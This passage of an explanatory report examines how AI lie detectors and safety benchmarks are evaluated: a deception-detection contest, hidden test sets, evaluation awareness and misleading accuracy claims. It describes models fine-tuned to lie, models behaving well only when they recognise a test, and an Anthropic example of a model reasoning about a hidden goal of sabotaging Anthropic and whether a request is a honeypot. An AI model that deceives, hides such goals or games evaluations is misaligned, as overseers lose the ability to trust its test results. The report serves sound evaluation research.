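3. Ask the judge whether the reply is honest or deceptive.
4. Ask again with the two options in the opposite order.

This raised the AUROC on Notus from 0.556 to 0.885. For the white-box track, EleutherAI added the suspect model's verdict on the conversation, which was presented to it as if another model had taken part. A linear probe contributed only when the conversation included tool use and the judge found no factual claim to check. These additions raised the average over both datasets from 0.926 to 0.945.

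EleutherAI had tried more than ten kinds of linear probe, which often did well on the development data but then fell towards chance, or below it, on the leaderboard. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its probes on 28 test sets, and each probe ranked lies significantly below honest answers on at least one set. The success of the FIBS probes, which *SynthDeception* (2026) follows up with a new dataset, is consistent with this, because the monitors they beat were given only an agent's actions, while EleutherAI's judge was given the whole conversation.

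### From the leaderboard to the hidden datasets

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. The hidden datasets were harder. When Al Zami and colleagues recomputed the averages of 30 published entries over the eight hidden datasets they could run themselves, the top entry scored 0.868.

Picking the luckiest of many submissions can explain only a little of this fall of about 0.10. A team could in theory have made more than 1,000 submissions. If each of the six combinations of dataset and model family had 400 transcripts, half of them lies, an average AUROC near 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.005. The best of 1,000 equally good versions would then score about 0.015 too high by luck. A team that used the scores of earlier versions to design each new one could have inflated its score more.

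The mix of datasets probably matters more. EleutherAI's white-box detector had already scored 0.903 on Notus, so the easy Iris data made the leaderboard average look high. No entry did well on one hidden dataset, based on the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, where the best white-box score was 0.610. The top entry therefore averaged at least 0.905 on the other seven.

The top score fell, but neither source shows whether the leaders kept their lead over other teams. EleutherAI wrote its account before the final ranking, and Al Zami and colleagues give places only for their own detectors. Al Zami and colleagues also trained a simple baseline, a plain probe that follows the recipe of the mean probe in Liars' Bench. It averaged 0.784 on the hidden sets, which would have put it fifth, 0.084 behind the best entry. On the validation data, SAIN led the contest's mean probe by about 0.33. The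 comparison is rough because the two probes may read different layers, but it suggests that the leaderboard exaggerated how much the best methods add to a simple probe.

Small technical choices also changed detectors' rankings considerably. Al Zami and colleagues' preselected main detector scored 0.657 and came 16th. When they gave it the suspect's written reasoning as well as the reply, it scored 0.758 and would have come 7th. The official white-box results are also in doubt. Many suspect models were ordinary models with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that made them lie. After a July 22 fix to the contest's software, it is unclear whether the official runs applied the adapters to the Qwen models. Without them, the probes would have read the activations of a model that had not learned to lie.

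The hidden data can still contain shortcuts. To check for them, Al Zami and colleagues again compared detectors with 1,000 random directions in the activations:

| Hidden dataset | Plain probe | Top 2.5% of random directions | Best white-box entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoblast | 0.766 | above 0.778 | 0.865 |
| Blood on the Clocktower | 0.505 | above 0.625 | 0.610 |
| AuditBench, hallucinated citations | 0.862 | above 0.859 | 0.945 |

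An AUROC of 0.862 on that dataset is weak evidence of lie detection, because a lucky random direction does equally well. The lies and honest answers there must differ in something easy to pick up, such as topic or wording. The plain probe beat the random range by more than 0.01 on only three of the eight datasets. The best entries beat the random range comfortably on seven, which is better evidence that they detect something useful, although a judge that reads the text can also use differences in wording.

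### EleutherAI's criticisms of the data

EleutherAI's main complaint is that Iris was trivial. The contest's judge baseline had an AUROC of 0.961 on it before any team had submitted, which left little room to tell good detectors apart. By the second week, EleutherAI had a detector that scored 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus. From then on, differences of a few thousandths on the leaderboard were weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a new kind of lie.

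Many of the lies were also false statements about the world, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. A judge can catch these by checking facts, without working out what the suspect believes. EleutherAI warns that this will work less well once suspects know more than their judges. The contest offered little insight into agents that mislead by leaving things out, without saying anything false.

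A judge can seem to detect a lie in a reply that contains no evidence of one. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired every question with the same reply, which claimed not to know the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others. Three judges separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Qwen 3.5 9B's own ability to answer a question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of 0.82. The judges were apparently guessing what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves. That is a reasonable guess for models trained on similar text, but it would be wrong for a model that had been trained to forget something. Guessing this way would also raise a judge's score on a hidden test made of ordinary trivia.

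A separate problem is that the contest's definition of a lie ignores whether the false statement is meant to be believed. EleutherAI gives an example from Liars' Bench in which the model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg, which would mislead no reader. All nine dataset teams used this definition, so their independence could not expose its faults.

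### AILuminate, a standing hidden test

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks, keeps a hidden safety test called AILuminate in continuous use. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable replies to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, as judged by specialised models. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language.

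Developers can use the public prompts with an open-source evaluator as often as they like. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes two further stages, an online practice test and an official test. The practice test uses MLCommons' private evaluator and a random half or so of "the full benchmark prompt set". Developers may use the results internally but not publish them under the MLCommons name. MLCommons runs the official test on the complete secret set. If the practice test includes secret prompts, developers can tune a chatbot against them before the official test, even without reading them.

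With 12,000 prompts, luck is a minor concern. If a chatbot passes 95% of them, its score has a standard error of 0.2 points, so picking the best of 50 equally good versions would add less than half a point. It is less certain that the secret prompts differ enough from the public ones. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and these were split between the practice and official tests. The official test is therefore a good check on memorisation, but it would not reliably show whether a chatbot has learned the style of these suppliers.

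### Refreshing a test

Even a secret test becomes less informative over time, because developers learn from their scores, prompts leak, and chatbots improve until nearly all of them pass. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) cites BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks on 57 ways they can fail. Among 26 benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. The longevity score measures how well a benchmark is protected against going stale, not how fast it does so.

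MLCommons keeps reserve prompts and plans to replace old ones when the data show a need, not on fixed dates. It bases this on *item response theory*, which test designers use for school and medical exams. In a common version, the chance that a model with skill s passes a prompt of difficulty b is

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(b − s))

On a prompt of difficulty 0, models with skills 1 and 2 pass 73% and 88% of the time, so the prompt separates them well. Models with skills 4 and 5 pass 98% and 99% of the time, so the prompt barely separates them and is due for retirement. After each change, MLCommons recomputes the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and orders new prompts to fill the gaps.

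Retiring easy prompts can lower a chatbot's score even when its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a chatbot passes 950 of 1,000 prompts, and MLCommons then removes 400 that every chatbot passes. The chatbot now passes 550 of 600, so its score falls from 95% to 92%. Comparing a new chatbot with an old one therefore requires running both on the refreshed set.

The same applies to a *time-split* test, in which all the test items are newer than the training data. A model cannot have memorised the new items, but they may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were.

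### Objections to hidden tests

Outsiders cannot check the labels of a test they cannot read. Turner and Kurzeja found the clues in TruthfulQA and HaluEval because both were public, and a secret version might have kept its flaws for years. Errors are especially likely when the labels concern beliefs, which is why Cooney and colleagues consider both the good and the bad results of earlier lie detectors hard to interpret. A contest can address this problem by publishing its data afterwards, and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for dataset builders, requires secrecy only until the competition ends. AILuminate cannot publish prompts it still uses, so MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt and why, send ambiguous cases to human reviewers, and report how much of the set people have checked. Publishing retired prompts would let outsiders do some of the checking themselves.

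Test prompts can also leak during testing, since whoever runs the chatbot ordinarily receives every prompt. Companies have relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs. In August 2026, Google described a technical alternative with partners including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that a Gemini Flash Lite model is run on confidential prompts inside a protected computing environment, where Google cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. This is a good way to keep prompts from leaking, but it doesn't limit what developers learn from repeated scores. The environment is also part of Google's own cloud, so evaluators depend on the cryptographic proof that it works as described.

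A hidden set written by the same people as the public one may repeat their blind spots. One remedy is to use new writers. Cadenza Labs recruited nine outside teams, and MLCommons, which relied on contracted suppliers for the first version, is opening its prompt writing to volunteers and public contributors. New writers bring new topics and styles, but if they follow the same definitions, their work does not test premise 3.

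Paying independent teams to create test data is expensive, while a random split of existing data costs almost nothing. Cadenza Labs offered each dataset team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing and another $15,000 if its data made the final contest. Nine teams at the full rate would cost $243,000, nearly five times the $50,000 prize fund. However, one hidden collection can serve every entrant. Spread over the 30 entries that Al Zami and colleagues compared, $243,000 is about $8,100 per entry.

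### Models that recognise a test

Secrecy cannot stop a chatbot from working out that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f of real situations, recognises a share q of test situations, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. If recognition is unrelated to how tempting the situation is, then

measured failure rate = f × (1 − q)

If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, an older model that misbehaves 10% of the time and recognises 20% of tests has a measured misbehaviour rate of 8%. A newer model that misbehaves 12% of the time and recognises 70% of tests has a measured rate of 3.6%. The newer model seems less than half as dangerous, although it misbehaves more often in use. The gain is illusory even if no developer has seen the test items.

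Anthropic has published an example of a model reasoning in this way. In the scenario, someone claims emergency authority and pressures the model to deploy another model. In its written reasoning, the model describes a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considers the security incident that an unauthorised deployment could cause, and then weighs the possibility that the request is a "test/honeypot". This one example shows that a model can consider whether it is being tested, but it does not provide an estimate of q.

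The problem is most serious for tests such as AILuminate that score the chatbot itself. There is no obvious reason why a separate guardrail that only labels prompts would behave differently in a test. Lie detectors are affected indirectly, because the model they are checking may lie differently when it recognises that a scenario is staged.

AILuminate's thousands of hazardous prompts would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons sends them through channels that the provider has approved. The provider therefore knows which traffic is a test, even if it never reads the prompts. Evaluators could check for special treatment by sending a small sample of similar prompts through ordinary accounts and comparing the replies. This would detect a provider that handles the test channel differently, but it would miss a model that recognises the prompts themselves, because that model would behave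 equally well in both channels.

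## What a claim of progress should report

A developer can run a good test and still mislead people, because most readers see only the headline. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a deceptive-advertising case against Workado, which sold a tool for recognising AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic text, although customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time. If that test contained only AI-generated text, as the wording suggests, the tool caught about 53% of it, and readers still cannot tell how often it mislabelled human writing as AI-generated.

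### One result, reported twice

Suppose a company announces that its new detector of malicious prompts "catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, 8 points more than a simple classifier". Every figure is correct, but the 90% is an average over four datasets, while the 1% comes only from the dataset the company used to set its threshold.

A full report would look like the table below. Each dataset has 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. The simple classifier counts words, and the company tuned it as carefully as its own detector. The trivial baseline flags any prompt above a certain length. For each method, the company chose a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts from the training source, then kept it fixed. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught, then the share of harmless prompts flagged.

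| Test data | New detector | Word counter | Length rule | Detector's lead in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 96% / 1% | 88% / 1% | 80% / 1% | +4.0 ± 1.5 |
| Jailbreaks from a forum | 90% / 3% | 84% / 2% | 22% / 2% | +2.5 ± 1.4 |
| Emails with planted instructions | 88% / 12% | 80% / 3% | 5% / 3% | −0.5 ± 2.0 |
| Outputs of software tools | 86% / 30% | 76% / 4% | 3% / 9% | −8.0 ± 3.0 |
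| Average | 90% / 12% | 82% / 3% | 28% / 4% | −0.5 ± 1.0 |

The threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts from the training source flags an average of 15% of harmless text on the other three datasets. The detector catches more attacks than the word counter on every dataset, but on emails and tool outputs it also flags far more harmless text. Its 8-point lead becomes a tie on average and an 8-point deficit on the worst dataset. The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the length rule catches 80% of those attacks without using their content.

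A high false positive rate can come from a badly placed threshold or from poor ranking, so the company should also report results with the threshold reset on each dataset. Suppose that at a 1% false positive rate on tool outputs, the detector would catch 70% of attacks and the word counter 62%. Someone with enough harmless tool outputs to reset the threshold might then prefer the detector after all. The fixed-threshold figures apply to everyone who uses the detector with its original threshold. Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate takes a lot of harmless text, since 5 false alarms in 500 prompts are consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%.

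The margins of error in the last column apply to the difference between two methods on the same prompts. If b is the number of prompts that only the new detector gets right, c the number that only the word counter gets right, and n the total, then

standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On the forum jailbreaks, b is 40 and c is 15, so the standard error is 0.74 points and the 95% margin of error is 1.4 points. If the two methods had the same accuracies but never failed on the same prompt, b would be 90, c would be 65, and the margin of error would be 2.4 points. So readers can't calculate the margin of error of a lead from the two accuracies alone.

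### What the scores leave out

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the baselines. If the company had left the word counter at its default settings, and this had lowered its accuracy by 5 points on each dataset, the new detector would have led on three datasets instead of two. Developers should report how many settings they tried for each method and which data they used to choose among them.

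The number of attempts also matters for the main result, and readers cannot know it unless the developer discloses it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying the model, the prompt and other details, to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the version. A researcher could pick three models whose results agree and present them as a check on robustness.

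Developers should also list every dataset they tried, including any they dropped. Adding a dataset can lower the worst score but never raise it, so reporting only the worst score favours developers who test on fewer datasets.

For each test set, readers need to know whether the training data included items from the same source or close copies of the test items, as PIGuard's did for BIPIA. If a developer says that no attack succeeded, readers need to know how many hours, how many queries and how much computing power the attackers used, and what access they had.

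Finally, a claim should state which cases it covers, including the kind of label. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored one prediction by a hallucination detector against annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, each with its usual metric. The score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00, so "span-level" results are comparable only if the annotation and the metric match. The fictional company could write, "On prompts from our training source and jailbreaks from one forum, our detector is 2.5 to 4 points more accurate than a tuned word counter. At the default threshold, it is worse on tool outputs." This is less impressive than the original headline, but a customer could base a decision on it.

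### Committing to the claim in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before running an experiment. Hofman and colleagues propose two stages of preregistration for predictive models. Before training, researchers record the question, the data split, the metrics and the baselines. They register again before opening the test set.

Choosing the metric before seeing the results prevents the common error of reporting only the most favorable one. Hofman and colleagues describe a study that predicted how widely social media posts would spread. A model could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts, largely because few posts do. The model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who saw both results could publish only the first.

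*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' statements about themselves, preregistered 13 expected outcomes, with numerical limits, before scoring the test set once. Nine came out exactly as specified and four did not, which readers could not have known without the written predictions.

On a public benchmark, though, nobody can verify that a developer registered the plan before looking at the results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, solve this by testing on something that does not exist yet:

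1. The researcher settles the procedure using current language models.
2. The researcher registers it, along with rules for which future models qualify.
3. The researcher runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

In their preregistered test, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model failed to do so on the next one. Across all the models tested, 72.7% of false results in one of their two tasks failed to carry over. Much of that could be luck. A false result in that task meant an answer rate of at least 53% on a sample of 100 items when the true rate was 50%. If answers were independent coin flips, 31% of runs would reach 53%, and 69% of those would fall short the next time. The protocol would still be useful, because it filters out lucky results as well as deliberately tuned ones.

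A developer of lie detectors could also preregister a training recipe and apply it to the next model released. But even with preregistration, an improvement on one test distribution doesn't establish an improvement on any other.

### Official guidance in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond a benchmark's scope. The draft also suggests considering results for individual items alongside averages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST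 to add worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures.

A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses 22 language models and three benchmarks to show how to estimate accuracy on the wider population of questions like those in a benchmark, not just on the fixed set. This gives a more realistic margin of error, but the margin does not cover questions from another source.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they leave out, and to record any change they make to the test along the way, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. However, the guidance is mainly about capabilities. It explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, the two areas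 where a developer of a jailbreak defence most needs help.

Among the scholarly checklists, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to covering the items above. Its 32 items, which 19 researchers agreed on, include the population a claim is about, the sources of training and test data, how the final model was selected, whether the baselines are appropriate, and where the findings are not expected to hold. The researchers wrote it for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, but say that parts of it could help research on new methods. None of the items covers how hard anyone tried to defeat the method.

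*Measuring what Matters* has a checklist for benchmark creators. Its eight recommendations include keeping some test items hidden, reporting uncertainty for all main scores and checking whether failures come from something other than the property under test. Creators are meant to publish their answers and explain any checklist item they skip.

### What is binding

None of this guidance is law. The FTC's order against Workado binds only that company. The commission approved the order on August 28, 2025, and it bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The case rested on a general ban on deceptive practices, so other companies that advertise an accuracy figure face a similar risk. It is less clear whether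 the ban covers a claim made only in a research paper.

The EU requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It was the only jurisdiction to do so when Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. The EU's Code of Practice now fills part of this gap. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers may comply with the law in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), and the European Commission began enforcing it only in August 2026.

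Other EU rules set accuracy and documentation requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used as safety components of products. The law firm VdA reports that, after a recent amendment, these rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products. None of these EU rules would generally require a researcher who publishes a new prompt detector to report the dataset on which it performed worst or how many versions the researcher tried.

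### What researchers do in practice

Voluntary reporting has been patchy. Of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. These figures are approximate because reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately. They also cover papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, before the NIST draft, rather than papers that claim a new method is better.

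Kapoor and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 400 papers from leading AI conferences, none of which met all of its criteria for reproducibility. Promises to share material later are unreliable. For 93% of 1,792 biomedical papers that included a promise to share data on request, the authors did not share it.

Checklists seem to help. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, included code and data. The organisers introduced a checklist the next year, and the share rose above 75%, although sharing remained optional. Norms were changing anyway, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase.

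### Objections to reporting rules

Small teams may struggle to meet these demands. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the burden but argue that errors are common enough to justify it, and they let authors and referees decide which items are relevant. Most of the items take little time or money. The fictional company needed only to run two crude methods on data it already had and separately publish the numbers it would otherwise have averaged. New labelled datasets and skilled attackers are expensive, but a team that can't afford them can make a narrower claim.

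People may also fill in a checklist without thinking. The NeurIPS figures show that more authors attached code, but not whether the code worked. The editors of one journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with seven. Asking for numbers makes empty answers harder, because an author can tick "yes" beside "Did you consider uncertainty?" without much thought but has to do a calculation to fill in the last column of the table above.

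Standard test batteries are meant to prevent illusory progress, but they could also cause it. *Measuring what Matters* warns that as researchers compete on a popular benchmark, their techniques become specialized to it. If every paper had to report results on the same five datasets, developers would tune their methods on all five and try to improve the worst of the five scores.

NIST's draft AI 200-2, released in August 2026, takes the opposite approach by offering organisations a way to build their own assessments instead of relying on what ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, calls "one-size-fits-all tests". But developers who choose their own tests can pick ones that make their products look good, and customers cannot easily compare products tested on different data. It would be safer to standardise the items in the report and change the datasets regularly, with someone other than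 the developer choosing at least one of them. If every developer also ran the same public word counter on its datasets, readers could at least see which ones were easy.
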